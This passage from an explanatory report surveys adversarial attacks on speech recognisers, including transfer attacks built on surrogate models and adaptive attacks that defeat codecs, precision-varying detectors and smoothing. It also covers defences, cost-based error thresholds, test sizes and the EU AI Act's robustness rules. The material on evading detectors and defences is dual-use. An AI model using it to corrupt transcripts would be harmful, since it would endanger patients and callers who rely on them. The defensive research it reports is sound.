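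The best recording still sounded noisy. Protopopov had planned to increase the weight on masking to 1 but stopped at 0.15, because the number of rounds grew exponentially with the weight. So even an attacker who has the recogniser's parameters still finds it difficult to make a recording that reliably produces a chosen sentence after playback and also escapes notice.

### Attacking a model without access to it

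An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can build the perturbation on a public model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target, but it often doesn't. Raina and colleagues tried six pairings of Whisper models, and no sound built for one model silenced the other, although the models share a design. Their explanation is that the end-of-text marker has no sound of its own, so each model can connect it with a different sound, whereas all models have to connect a word like "zoo" with much the same sound. Building a sound on several models together helped only for some combinations.

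Two 2026 studies of untargeted attacks had very different results. In one, Xie and colleagues trained a noise generator on wav2vec 2.0 and tested its output on HuBERT, a similar CTC recogniser, and on Whisper-small. HuBERT's word error rate rose from 2 per cent to as much as 19 per cent, while Whisper-small's stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4 per cent. Three variations of the attack, including a universal perturbation and a generator trained on HuBERT, did no better against Whisper-small.

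Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, built their attack on Whisper-small and changed speech in another way. An encoder E turns the recording into features that represent its speech sounds, the attacker adds δ to these features, and a vocoder V, a network that generates sound from features, produces a new recording:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ)

The gradient passes back through Whisper-small and the vocoder to the features. The result is a new rendering of the whole utterance with slightly different speech sounds and no separate layer of noise. Whisper-large, which the search never used, had a word error rate of 52.96 per cent on these recordings.

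| | Xie and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | wav2vec 2.0 (CTC) | Whisper-small (sequence-to-sequence) |
| Change to the recording | Noise added to three seconds | Whole utterance generated anew |
| Limit on the change | A hundredth of the speech's energy | A limit on the change to the features |
| WER on the surrogate | 11–36% | 75% |
| WER on CTC models | HuBERT 5–19% | HuBERT 40%, wav2vec 2.0 42% |
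| WER on sequence-to-sequence models | Whisper-small 4–5% | Whisper-large 53% |

The choice of surrogate explains part of the gap, since attacks should transfer more easily from one Whisper model to another than from a CTC model to Whisper. It can't explain the whole gap, because the attack by Liao and colleagues also transferred from Whisper to the CTC models. Several conventional noise attacks that they built on the same surrogate often left the CTC models near their normal error rates. On average across the other recognisers, WER was 26.6 percentage points higher with their method than with the strongest noise attack. So the method seems to matter at least as much as the surrogate, although nobody can exactly match the strength of two such different kinds of change.

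Regenerating the speech does not by itself cause the errors, since WER was only 6.6 per cent when Liao and colleagues left out the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser. Ten volunteers judged 86 per cent of the pairs of original and altered recordings indistinguishable, and their transcripts of the altered speech had a WER of 5.47 per cent. The listening test was small, but it suggests that people still hear the right words. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 may have been easier targets than an unrelated recogniser would be, because the encoder, WavLM, learns from unlabelled speech in much the same way as they do.

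Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's design protects it from attacks built on CTC models. They suggest that its decoder can use context to repair damaged sounds, that it receives a spectrogram instead of raw samples, and that it can draw on clean speech before and after the noise. These reasons are plausible but untested. The design doesn't protect Whisper from every attack, because ordinary noise attacks built on Whisper-small itself gave that model a WER of between 61 and 79 per cent in tests by Liao and colleagues. Nobody has yet reported testing Whisper against a feature-based attack built on a CTC model.

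The new method may also work better when the recordings are played aloud. Liao and colleagues played altered versions of 100 utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. WER was 78.23 per cent, compared with 7.45 per cent for the unaltered speech. They call the test preliminary because it involved three speakers and one indoor setting. The task was also easier than Protopopov's, which counted only the exact sentence as a success.

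An attacker without access to a recogniser therefore has a fair chance of spoiling its transcripts, but cannot be sure without trying. The chance of making it produce a particular sentence is much lower. Xie and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Abdullah and colleagues, which found that such targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real systems. A transcript with half its words wrong hides what someone said, but a reader will probably notice that something is wrong. Changing "fifteen" to "fifty" and leaving the rest intact normally requires access to the model itself, which anyone can download if the service runs an unmodified public model such as Whisper.

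## Can a speech recogniser be defended, and at what cost?

Defences can make attacks on a recogniser weaker or easier to hear. But in the tests published so far, an attacker who had the model's parameters and knew the defence could still cause many errors. Most defences also add some errors on ordinary speech.

### Adaptive attacks

Many defences place an extra step C, such as a filter, in front of the recogniser f. An attacker who doesn't know about this step looks for a perturbation δ to the recording x that raises the loss of f(x + δ). In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to raise the loss of f(C(x + δ)), the output of the defended system.

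Testing a defence only against older attacks gives little evidence that it works, because those attacks are fragile. A little random noise broke Carlini and Wagner's recordings, so almost any step that alters the sound will seem to work against them. An attacker who includes that step in the search can often find a perturbation that survives it, as attackers did with simulated rooms. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that stronger or adaptive attacks have broken the vast majority of defences proposed in machine learning.

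### Training on attacked audio

Adversarial training adds attacked recordings, with their correct transcripts, to the training data. For each recording the software searches for the most damaging perturbation within a limit ε, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the damage:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct transcript. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies this defence in a common arrangement, where an organisation downloads a public model such as Whisper, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own recordings and keeps the resulting parameters private. An attacker can't see those parameters but can download the same public model and use it as the surrogate.

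A shared base helps the attacker because fine-tuning starts from the public parameters and seems to leave much of the model's behaviour in place. For a small perturbation, the loss of the private model is approximately

L_private(x + δ) ≈ L_private(x) + ∇L_private(x) · δ

The attacker points δ in the direction that raises the public model's loss fastest. If the two models' gradients still point in similar directions, the product on the right is large and the private model fails too. More fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem. When Nafez and colleagues increased the Polish training data from 30 to 1,000 hours, word error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82 per cent.

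The paper that proposes the TransferBreaker method averages its main results over four models and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), with perturbations that had about a five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a word error rate of 16.4 per cent on clean speech and 92.6 per cent under attacks built on the public model. Standard adversarial training gave 20.3 and 42.8 per cent, and TransferBreaker gave 18.9 and 27.8 per cent.

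TransferBreaker trains the private model on perturbations built on the public model, which an outsider is most likely to use, and on others built from both models' gradients. It also penalises the private model when its internal features for an attacked recording differ from the public model's features for the clean one. For Whisper-medium, one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech took 5.2 hours, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

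Nafez and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses the TransferBreaker method to train a surrogate. The results for Whisper-medium in Polish show how much of the protection depends on what the attacker lacks:

| What the attacker has | WER with TransferBreaker |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% |
| The public model | 24.2% |
| The public model and the defence method | 44.1% |
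| The public model, the defence method and the private training data | 48.6% |
| The private model's parameters | 57.5% |

The same model with ordinary fine-tuning had a WER of 86.7 per cent when the attacker had only the public model, so TransferBreaker helps even in the last row. But it does no better there than standard adversarial training, which gave 57.0 per cent. All these attacks were untargeted and used sound files. Nafez and colleagues didn't test whether the training also prevents an attacker from inserting a chosen sentence.

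### Filtering and re-encoding the sound

Filters are meant to remove the perturbation before the recording reaches the recogniser, so the organisation doesn't have to retrain the model. Nafez and colleagues tried two on the fine-tuned Whisper-medium. The first, a neural network that removes ordinary background noise, raised the clean WER in Polish from 9.6 to 10.9 per cent and lowered the WER under attack only from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent. The second was diffusion purification, in which a network trained to reconstruct speech from noise regenerates the recording. It lowered the WER under attack to 51.8 per cent but raised the clean WER to 23.1 per cent. The attacker had only the public model and did not account for the filters, so an adaptive attacker would probably cause more errors.

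A neural codec, a network that compresses sound, can also serve as a filter. Its encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook. Further codebooks encode the remaining error, and a decoder rebuilds the sound. A perturbation disappears if it is too small to change which entries are nearest.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested codecs as a defence for the base version of Whisper, which had a word error rate (WER) of 5.25 per cent on clean recordings. An untargeted attacker with the model's parameters raised the WER to 38.46 per cent, while random noise within the same limit had almost no effect. Passing the attacked recordings through a codec called Mimi lowered the WER to 8.94 per cent, but the attacker did not know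 about the codec.

An adaptive attack is difficult here because the choice of the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient. If a codebook has only the entries 0 and 1, for example, the values 0.40 and 0.42 both become 0, so a small change appears to have no effect and the attacker can't tell which way to move. One standard solution is to compute the gradient as if the codec returned its input unchanged. With this method, and with perturbations allowed to be five times as large as before, WER through Mimi was only 7.04 per cent. The attacker therefore did worse than before, despite having more knowledge and more freedom. The test used half as many recordings, so the comparison isn't exact, but the most likely explanation is that the attack was poor.

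Prescott and colleagues then tried a better approximation. While searching for the perturbation, they replaced the nearest entry with an average of all entries, weighted by

w_j ∝ exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ)

where r is the value to encode, e_j is a codebook entry and τ controls how strongly the nearest entry dominates. With τ = 0.2, the value 0.40 becomes about 0.27 and 0.42 becomes about 0.31, so the attacker can see the effect of a small change. This attack raised WER substantially in codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks. Against the unaware attacker, a moderate number had seemed best, and that advantage largely disappeared. Someone who had chosen the codec's settings from the first test would have chosen them for a benefit that an informed attacker can remove. Even the improved attack may not be the strongest possible, since Prescott and colleagues didn't tune it for each codec.

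### Changing the precision and detecting attacks

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defend a speech recogniser by running the same model in a number format picked at random for each recording, from one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats. The formats round intermediate results differently, which rarely changes the transcript of ordinary speech but can disrupt a perturbation that an attacker has fitted to one exact calculation.

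Varying the number format between runs did not change clean WER on LibriSpeech test-clean, which stayed at 2.04 per cent for a CTC recogniser trained with 32-bit numbers. The attacker knew the recogniser's parameters and built a perturbation for 32-bit numbers to make it output a chosen sentence. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 100 per cent to about 61 per cent, counting only runs that produced the exact sentence. This is a weak defence, partly because one run in three still uses the format the attacker prepared for. A failed attack also doesn't restore the correct transcript. WER against the attacker's text averaged only 10.93 per cent, so most of the attacker's words still appeared.

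Comparing the transcripts from all three formats works better as a detector. The software computes the WER between each pair of transcripts and flags the recording if they differ more than is usual for ordinary speech. In 83 of 100 attacks on the CTC recogniser, one of the 16-bit formats no longer gave the attacker's exact sentence, so the transcripts disagreed. Pizarro and colleagues measure detection by the probability that a random attacked recording looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector scored 0.92 for this recogniser and between 0.77 and 0.86 for Whisper. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty about each token, scored at least 0.94 on both but needs access to the token probabilities.

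A detector doesn't change clean transcripts, so it doesn't raise WER, but it can flag clean recordings by mistake. It also can't recover what the speaker said, and someone must decide what to do with the recordings it flags.

Pizarro and colleagues built an adaptive attack by searching for one perturbation that works in all three formats. The attack produced the chosen sentence every time. In tests on German speech, the detection score for the 32-bit CTC recogniser fell from 0.92 to 0.48, no better than guessing. Combining the comparison with DistriBlock's measure of uncertainty didn't stop the attack, but the attacker needed much more noise. The noise needed to evade the simple comparison was about 18 dB quieter than the speech, but in the most demanding combination it was about as loud as the speech. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that people would easily notice such an attack, but a service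 that transcribes thousands of calls automatically may have nobody listening.

### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works, because the attack may just have been a bad one, as the codec tests illustrate. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical guarantee about every perturbation within a limit, including those nobody has thought of.

The usual method is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to each sample, with standard deviation σ, runs the model on many noisy copies and takes a vote. If an attacker's perturbation is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and of the attacked recording are nearly indistinguishable as groups, so the vote should come out the same. For a classifier that chooses the same label with probability at least p under noise, the label can't change as long as

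‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the samples, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99, R is about 2.33σ.

Transcripts are harder to vote on than labels. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so they voted word by word on 16 copies. They also fine-tuned the recogniser, DeepSpeech2, on noisy speech. At their stronger noise setting, the word error rate (WER) on 100 clean test recordings rose from 8 to 14 per cent. An adaptive attacker who knew the defence and the model's parameters could still get a transcript close to the chosen sentence, with a WER of 6 per cent measured against that sentence. But the attack needed a perturbation only 8 dB quieter than the speech, compared with 27 dB for the undefended model. The perturbation therefore had about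 nine times the amplitude and was clearly audible.

That result comes from an attack, so it isn't a guarantee. Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts, called a certificate. If the transcript from a noisy run is within a WER of k from some sentence with probability at least p, then after any perturbation smaller than R it is still within k of that sentence with probability above one half. They did not compute the certificate, because a useful one needs thousands of runs per recording.

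A rough calculation suggests that the certificate would cover very little. "Give the patient fifteen milligrams now" has about 40,000 samples, so the smoothing noise has a total size of about √40,000 × σ, or 200σ. With p = 0.99, the certificate covers perturbations up to 2.33σ, about 86 times smaller than the noise. If the noise is 9 dB quieter than the speech, as it roughly was in the stronger setting, the certified perturbations are about 48 dB quieter than the speech. The attack on the undefended model needed a perturbation 27 dB quieter than the speech, which is far too loud for the guarantee to cover. The defended model's real limit is somewhere between 48 dB below the speech, which would be the limit of the guarantee, and 8 dB below, where a known attack succeeds.

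The proof also allows errors that matter, such as writing "fifty" for "fifteen". That mistake gives a WER of 17 per cent in this sentence, so a certificate with k set at 20 per cent permits it. The certificate also protects only the model's usual transcript, which may already be wrong.

Certificates for simpler tasks are practical to compute but cover only very small perturbations. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a spoken-keyword classifier. It was correct, with some certified limit, on about 92 per cent of clips, but the median limit was 66 to 84 dB below the speech level, depending on the noise setting. Even at 66 dB below, the perturbation has only about one two-thousandth of the speech's amplitude. At each setting, the median clip had reached the highest limit that 10,000 runs can prove, and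 accuracy hardly fell as the noise increased, so stronger noise might extend the guarantee to larger perturbations.

The certificate's protection depends on the kind of change as well as its size. Delaying a recording by a few samples leaves it sounding the same but can produce a ‖δ‖₂ too large for the certificate to cover. The certificate also doesn't cover strong echoes or the attack by Liao and colleagues that regenerates the whole utterance, which also survived several practical defences. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, on speaker recognition, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) note that the guarantee doesn't carry over to other ways of measuring a perturbation, such as the largest change to any one sample, although smoothing performed well there in practice. Park and colleagues add that a certificate for noise added to the log-mel features doesn't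 directly cover changes to the waveform, so two certificates with the same R can protect against different changes.

### The cost on ordinary speech

The measured costs range from nothing to more than twice as many errors:

| Defence | Test | Clean WER without | Clean WER with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random precision | CTC recogniser, English | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| Random precision, worst case | Sequence-to-sequence recogniser, English | 2.87% | 3.84% |
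| Noise removal | Whisper-medium, Polish | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| TransferBreaker | Four models, three languages | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | Four models, three languages | 16.4% | 20.3% |
| Smoothing with fine-tuning | DeepSpeech2, English | 8% | 14% |
| Diffusion purification | Whisper-medium, Polish | 9.6% | 23.1% |

The codec probably added less than two percentage points to Whisper's WER on unattacked recordings, because even attacked recordings had a WER of only 7.04 per cent through Mimi in the weaker adaptive test. The tests differ in language, model and difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little. Random precision reduced accuracy the least, but an adaptive attacker could easily defeat it. TransferBreaker's 2.5-point increase amounts to 25 extra errors per thousand words, and whether that is acceptable depends on how likely and how harmful an attack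 is.

The loss of accuracy from defending a model can also disappear when the sound is poor. Nafez and colleagues tested three of their models on Polish speech with background voices and with mobile phone compression. With phone compression, TransferBreaker led to fewer errors than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models. Whisper-medium's error rate, for example, was 15.6 per cent instead of 17.8. With background voices, TransferBreaker led to fewer errors on two models and slightly more on Whisper-medium, at 13.2 per cent compared with 12.9.

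## How is an acceptable error rate set when nobody is causing the errors?

Whether 25 extra errors per thousand words are too many depends on how much harm the errors do. When errors happen by chance, an operator can calculate this. The operator estimates the harm from each kind of mistake and combines it with the recogniser's probability that its interpretation is right to decide when the system should act.

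### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a recogniser gives probability p that someone has said "open the door". If the system opens the door and the interpretation is wrong, the false action costs C_FA. If the system does nothing and the interpretation was right, the missed action costs C_FR. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) · C_FA and the expected cost of not acting is p · C_FR, so acting is cheaper when

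(1 − p) · C_FA < p · C_FR

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If acting on a misheard command is as bad as rejecting a correctly heard one, the system should act whenever p, the probability that it heard correctly, is above 0.5. For a front door, opening on a misheard command might be 1,000 times worse than making the resident repeat the command, so the threshold would be 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

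Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the operator has to decide how many ignored commands would be as bad as one false opening, but doesn't have to put a price on a burglary. That number also limits the error rate. When p is just above 0.999, about one opening in 1,000 is a mistake, and openings with a higher p are mistakes less often.

This works only if p is a true probability, so that out of 1,000 interpretations with p = 0.9, about 900 are right. Many systems produce scores without this property, so their operators have to choose the threshold from test results. The best choice depends on how often each kind of case occurs. In the first section's invented example, a bank tested its software on five calls from an account's owner and five from strangers. Suppose accepting a stranger costs ten times as much as rejecting the owner. The table gives the total cost for that test and for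 1,000 calls of which only ten come from strangers, counting each rejected call from the owner as 1.

| Operating threshold | Cost if 5 of 10 calls come from strangers | Cost if 10 of 1,000 calls come from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 11 | 218 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 396 |

The strictest threshold has the lowest total cost in the test and the highest in the second case, although the software and the cost of each mistake are the same in both. A bank that copied its threshold from the test would reject 396 calls from its own customers to stop four strangers.

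### Asking again instead of deciding

In 1970 Chow worked out when a system should decline to decide. Let an error cost 1 and a referral, such as asking the speaker again, cost d. If the best interpretation has probability p, deciding costs 1 − p on average. Referring is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the system should refer when

p < 1 − d

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral has a penalty of d = 0.2 and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. The system then only has to determine whether one answer has a probability above 0.8, since the decision is the same at 0.88 and at 0.96. With two possible answers, a referral is never worthwhile if its penalty is above 0.5, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

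Suppose writing down the wrong dose is a hundred times as bad as asking the speaker to repeat it. The system should then ask whenever the probability of its best answer is below 0.99, so the recogniser that gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.52 and "fifty" 0.45 should ask. The penalty for asking can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Interrupting a surgeon during an operation is worse than interrupting someone at a desk.

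The same comparison works when one mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly opening the front door is 1,000 times as bad as ignoring a real command, and asking a question is 0.2 times as bad, the system should ignore the command when p is below 0.2, open the door when p is above 0.9998, and ask in between. This assumes that asking always resolves the uncertainty.

People who check a machine's output miss errors too. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes this in a rule for software that reads printed documents, but the mathematics also applies to speech. If an error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed item is still wrong with probability r, review is worthwhile only when

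p < 1 − r − c/L

If a wrong dose costs £1,000 and a review costs £5, a perfect reviewer should check every transcript whose probability of being correct, p, is below 0.995. The limit falls to 0.975 if the reviewer leaves 2 per cent of items wrong, and to 0.895 if the reviewer leaves 10 per cent wrong. In the last case, referring a transcript with p = 0.95 would double the chance of an error, from 5 to 10 per cent. An organisation therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rate before counting them as a safeguard.

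Errors in p are harder to correct for. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For a recogniser, that could mean a stricter threshold for drug names than for ordinary words.

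Parashar and colleagues used their error detector to build a system that asks speakers to repeat only the doubtful words. It assigns a cost c_I to each interruption and c_R to each word the speaker has to repeat. For each word k, the detector estimates m_k, the number of errors that a repetition would correct there. Asking about n neighbouring words is worthwhile when

m_1 + … + m_n > c_I + n · c_R

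Suppose an interruption carries the same penalty as one wrong word, and each repeated word adds a twentieth of that. Four words with estimates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 total 1.7, which exceeds the penalty of 1.2, so the system asks for a repetition. It doesn't ask about a single word with an estimate of 0.9, because the penalty would be 1.05. The detector learns from pairs of recordings, one from a distant microphone and one from a close one, so that it flags errors that a clearer recording would fix. Asking for a repetition doesn't help if two words sound the same.

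On distant-microphone recordings of meetings, where about 30 per cent of words were wrong, the system removed 23 per cent of the errors when the answers were synthesised speech and 16 per cent when they came from the speakers' close microphones. A language model that corrected the transcript without interrupting anyone removed 6 per cent. But the better results required the equivalent of about five interruptions and twenty repeated words every minute. Few people would put up with that in a meeting, and the word error rate would still be 23 to 25 per cent.

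No real speaker has yet answered the system's questions. Parashar and colleagues also warn that the system may interrupt people with less common accents more often, but they haven't measured this. It counts all wrong words equally, so it is no more likely to ask about a dose than about an article such as "the". A hospital could multiply each m_k by the harm that an error in that word would do.

### Limits taken from elsewhere

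All these rules need someone to supply the costs. Many organisations avoid this by borrowing a limit.

A common limit is the error rate of the people the software replaces. If typists get one dose in 500 wrong, the recogniser must do at least as well. The comparison is fair only if both work from the same recordings, and even then the recogniser can do more harm at the same error rate. Suppose a proofreader catches 90 per cent of the typists' mistakes, because many are obvious misspellings, but only 60 per cent of the recogniser's, because its output reads fluently. With equal error rates, four times as many wrong doses would get past the proofreader with the recogniser as with the typists.

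Engineers use integrity levels to set acceptable failure rates for safety equipment. In the international standard IEC 61508, a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail in fewer than one in ten demands at level 1. Each higher level divides the limit by ten, down to one in 10,000 at level 4. Engineers choose the level based on how much the function must reduce risk. A recogniser that misses a spoken "stop" once in 50 times would meet level 1 at best. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and check the system, since design faults don't occur at random. Errors caused by an accent or by silence are more like design faults than failures from wear, so a failure rate alone describes them poorly.

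Other limits come from the risks a society already accepts. In 1969 Starr compared various activities' deaths per hour of exposure with their benefits, and treated past behaviour as evidence of what the public finds acceptable. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* reports his best-known result, that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones. By that reasoning, someone who dictates a private message should tolerate far more errors than a patient whose doctor dictates a prescription.

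People may have put up with past risks only because they lacked information or alternatives, so their behaviour may not show what they find acceptable. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting a risk in isolation. An error rate that is acceptable when the alternative is no record at all may be unacceptable when a careful typist is available. Research on risk perception has also found that people object more to risks they dread, cannot control or consider unfairly shared, so the number of deaths alone does not determine whether a risk is acceptable.

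Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has put numbers on tolerable risk. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for almost all workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

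Turning such a limit into an error rate takes several assumptions. Suppose a patient receives 20 dictated drug orders a year, and one in 100 wrong doses that reach a patient is fatal. If a fraction e of the orders leads to a wrong dose, the yearly risk of death is 20 × e × 0.01, or 0.2e. Keeping that risk below 1 in 10,000 means that fewer than one order in 2,000 can go wrong, and keeping it below 1 in a million means fewer than one in 200,000. These figures count only errors that nobody catches, so the recogniser could make more.

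HSE describes its numbers as guidelines and says they rarely decide a case. Most industries do much better than the upper limits; construction, for example, had one death per 21,438 workers in 1999–2000. Public concern can also matter more than the average risk. Gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the lowest of the three figures. HSE still took action because some landlords were putting tenants at greater risk by avoiding simple checks.

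### Who bears the risk and who decides

The cost rule weighs C_FA against C_FR as though one person bore both. Often different people do. A hospital saves typing time, but the patient is harmed if a transcription error leads to the wrong dose. A third party may set the threshold. Whisper's developers, for example, chose the default settings for discarding doubtful passages without knowing whose speech it would transcribe or how people would use the text.

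A serious objection to the cost rule is therefore that costs to different people cannot simply be added. Adding them requires weights, and HSE notes that there are no agreed weights for, say, a child's death compared with an elderly person's. A lower total can also hide a loss to one group. In the earlier example, 1,000 people had 5,000 errors, 2,000 of them among the 100 people with a less common accent. Suppose an update cuts the total to 4,500 but raises that group's errors to 2,500. The other 900 people gain more than the 100 lose, but the 100 already had the worst service and probably had no say in the decision.

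Letting the people at risk set the limit can lead to overspending. *Risk within reason* argues that spending on safety is likely to become extravagant when those people don't share the cost. A patient who pays nothing for checking might want two pharmacists to listen to every recording, even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere in the hospital.

HSE's framework combines the two concerns by first setting a maximum risk that nobody should have to bear, whatever the benefit to others, and then comparing costs and benefits below that maximum. The comparison may favour safety, so that a risk can be left in place only if the cost of reducing it is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This partly answers the objection, because no group can end up above the maximum. However, someone still has to choose the maximum, and below it the framework still adds together costs to different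 people.

For a speech recogniser, the same approach would mean setting a maximum rate of critical errors for every group of speakers, then using overall cost to choose among the systems that meet it.

### Averages and minimum gates

Buyers often combine all of a recogniser's qualities into one score. Lonkar proves that no weighted average can guarantee the quality that matters most. If a buyer rates recognisers on ten qualities, including speed, punctuation and the accuracy of doses, and weights each at 10 per cent, a system that is perfect on nine qualities but gets every dose wrong scores 90. It ranks above a system that scores 80 on every quality, including doses.

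Giving doses a larger weight makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Even with a weight of 50 per cent, the system that gets every dose wrong and everything else right scores 50 and would beat one that scores 45 on everything. Ontario used weighted scoring to choose note-taking software for doctors, as the section on medical notes describes.

Lonkar's alternative is a set of gates, each with a limit that the system must meet regardless of its other results. A system passes if

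S ≥ τ, and U_g ≤ η_g for every gate g

S is the average score and τ is the lowest average allowed. η_g is the highest acceptable error rate for gate g, such as doses or drug names, and U_g is the highest error rate still consistent with the test results. The average can still rank the systems that pass. The buyer has to set the limits before seeing the results, because it is tempting to relax a gate that a favourite product has failed.

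Gates can be too rigid, because a system that narrowly misses one limit is rejected even if it is far better on everything else and the limit was partly a guess. That is a reason to have few gates and to reserve them for errors that would cause serious harm. Setting a gate for every quality would exclude useful products for minor faults.

### How much testing a limit requires

A test without any critical errors doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still consistent with a clean test, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

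(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester needs about 3,000 error-free trials to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, or 2,995 by Lonkar's exact formula. A claim of fewer than one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials. At two and a half seconds each, 30,000 short drug orders make about 21 hours of speech, and someone has to check every dose. That is feasible for a large company. A claim of fewer than one in a million would need about three million trials.

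A good system can easily fail such a test. A recogniser that gets one dose in 20,000 wrong has half the error rate allowed by a limit of one in 10,000, but it has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. With exactly one error in n trials, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 30,000 trials support only a rate below about one in 6,300. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 47,000 trials with no more than that one error. Developers who want a reasonable chance of passing therefore need a much larger test or a much better system than the limit implies.

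The number of trials each gate needs also grows with the number of gates. If a buyer tests seven gates at 95 per cent confidence each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 35 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent, the buyer can divide that 5 per cent equally among the gates. Each gate then needs about 4.9/p error-free trials instead of 3/p, where p is the error limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, that is about 49,000 trials.

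Independence is usually the weakest assumption. If 300 people each read 100 orders, an accent that causes one error will probably cause more, so the 30,000 recordings contain less information than 30,000 recordings of different people. Statisticians often approximate the equivalent number of independent trials by

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of recordings per speaker and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same speaker. Even with ρ at only 0.05, the 30,000 recordings are worth about 5,000, and a clean test supports a rate below about one in 1,700 instead of one in 10,000.

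The reference transcripts must also have an error rate below the limit. If the transcribers get one dose in 1,000 wrong, most of the apparent errors of a very good recogniser will be theirs, so at least two people should check each dose. New trials are needed for a new microphone or a new group of speakers, and the 3/n rule does not apply when an attacker chooses the input.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

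European law has no numerical limit on errors. Article 15 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, must state the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

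Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use them. The law mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. For deliberate attacks, providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. The same duty covers tampering with training data or pre-trained components, which matters to anyone who fine-tunes a public recogniser.

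This leaves the provider to decide how accurate the system must be. A provider of dictation software might declare only a word error rate. It is open to interpretation whether the share of doses transcribed wrongly is also a "relevant" measure that the provider must declare. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. There is a good reason not to set a number, however, since a single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The law instead directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

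Many speech systems fall outside Article 15 because they aren't high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude most smart-home appliances whose failure would cause only discomfort or higher energy bills, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. A company that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become a provider and take on all of a provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). That could affect a company that turns a public recogniser into a product for a high-risk use.

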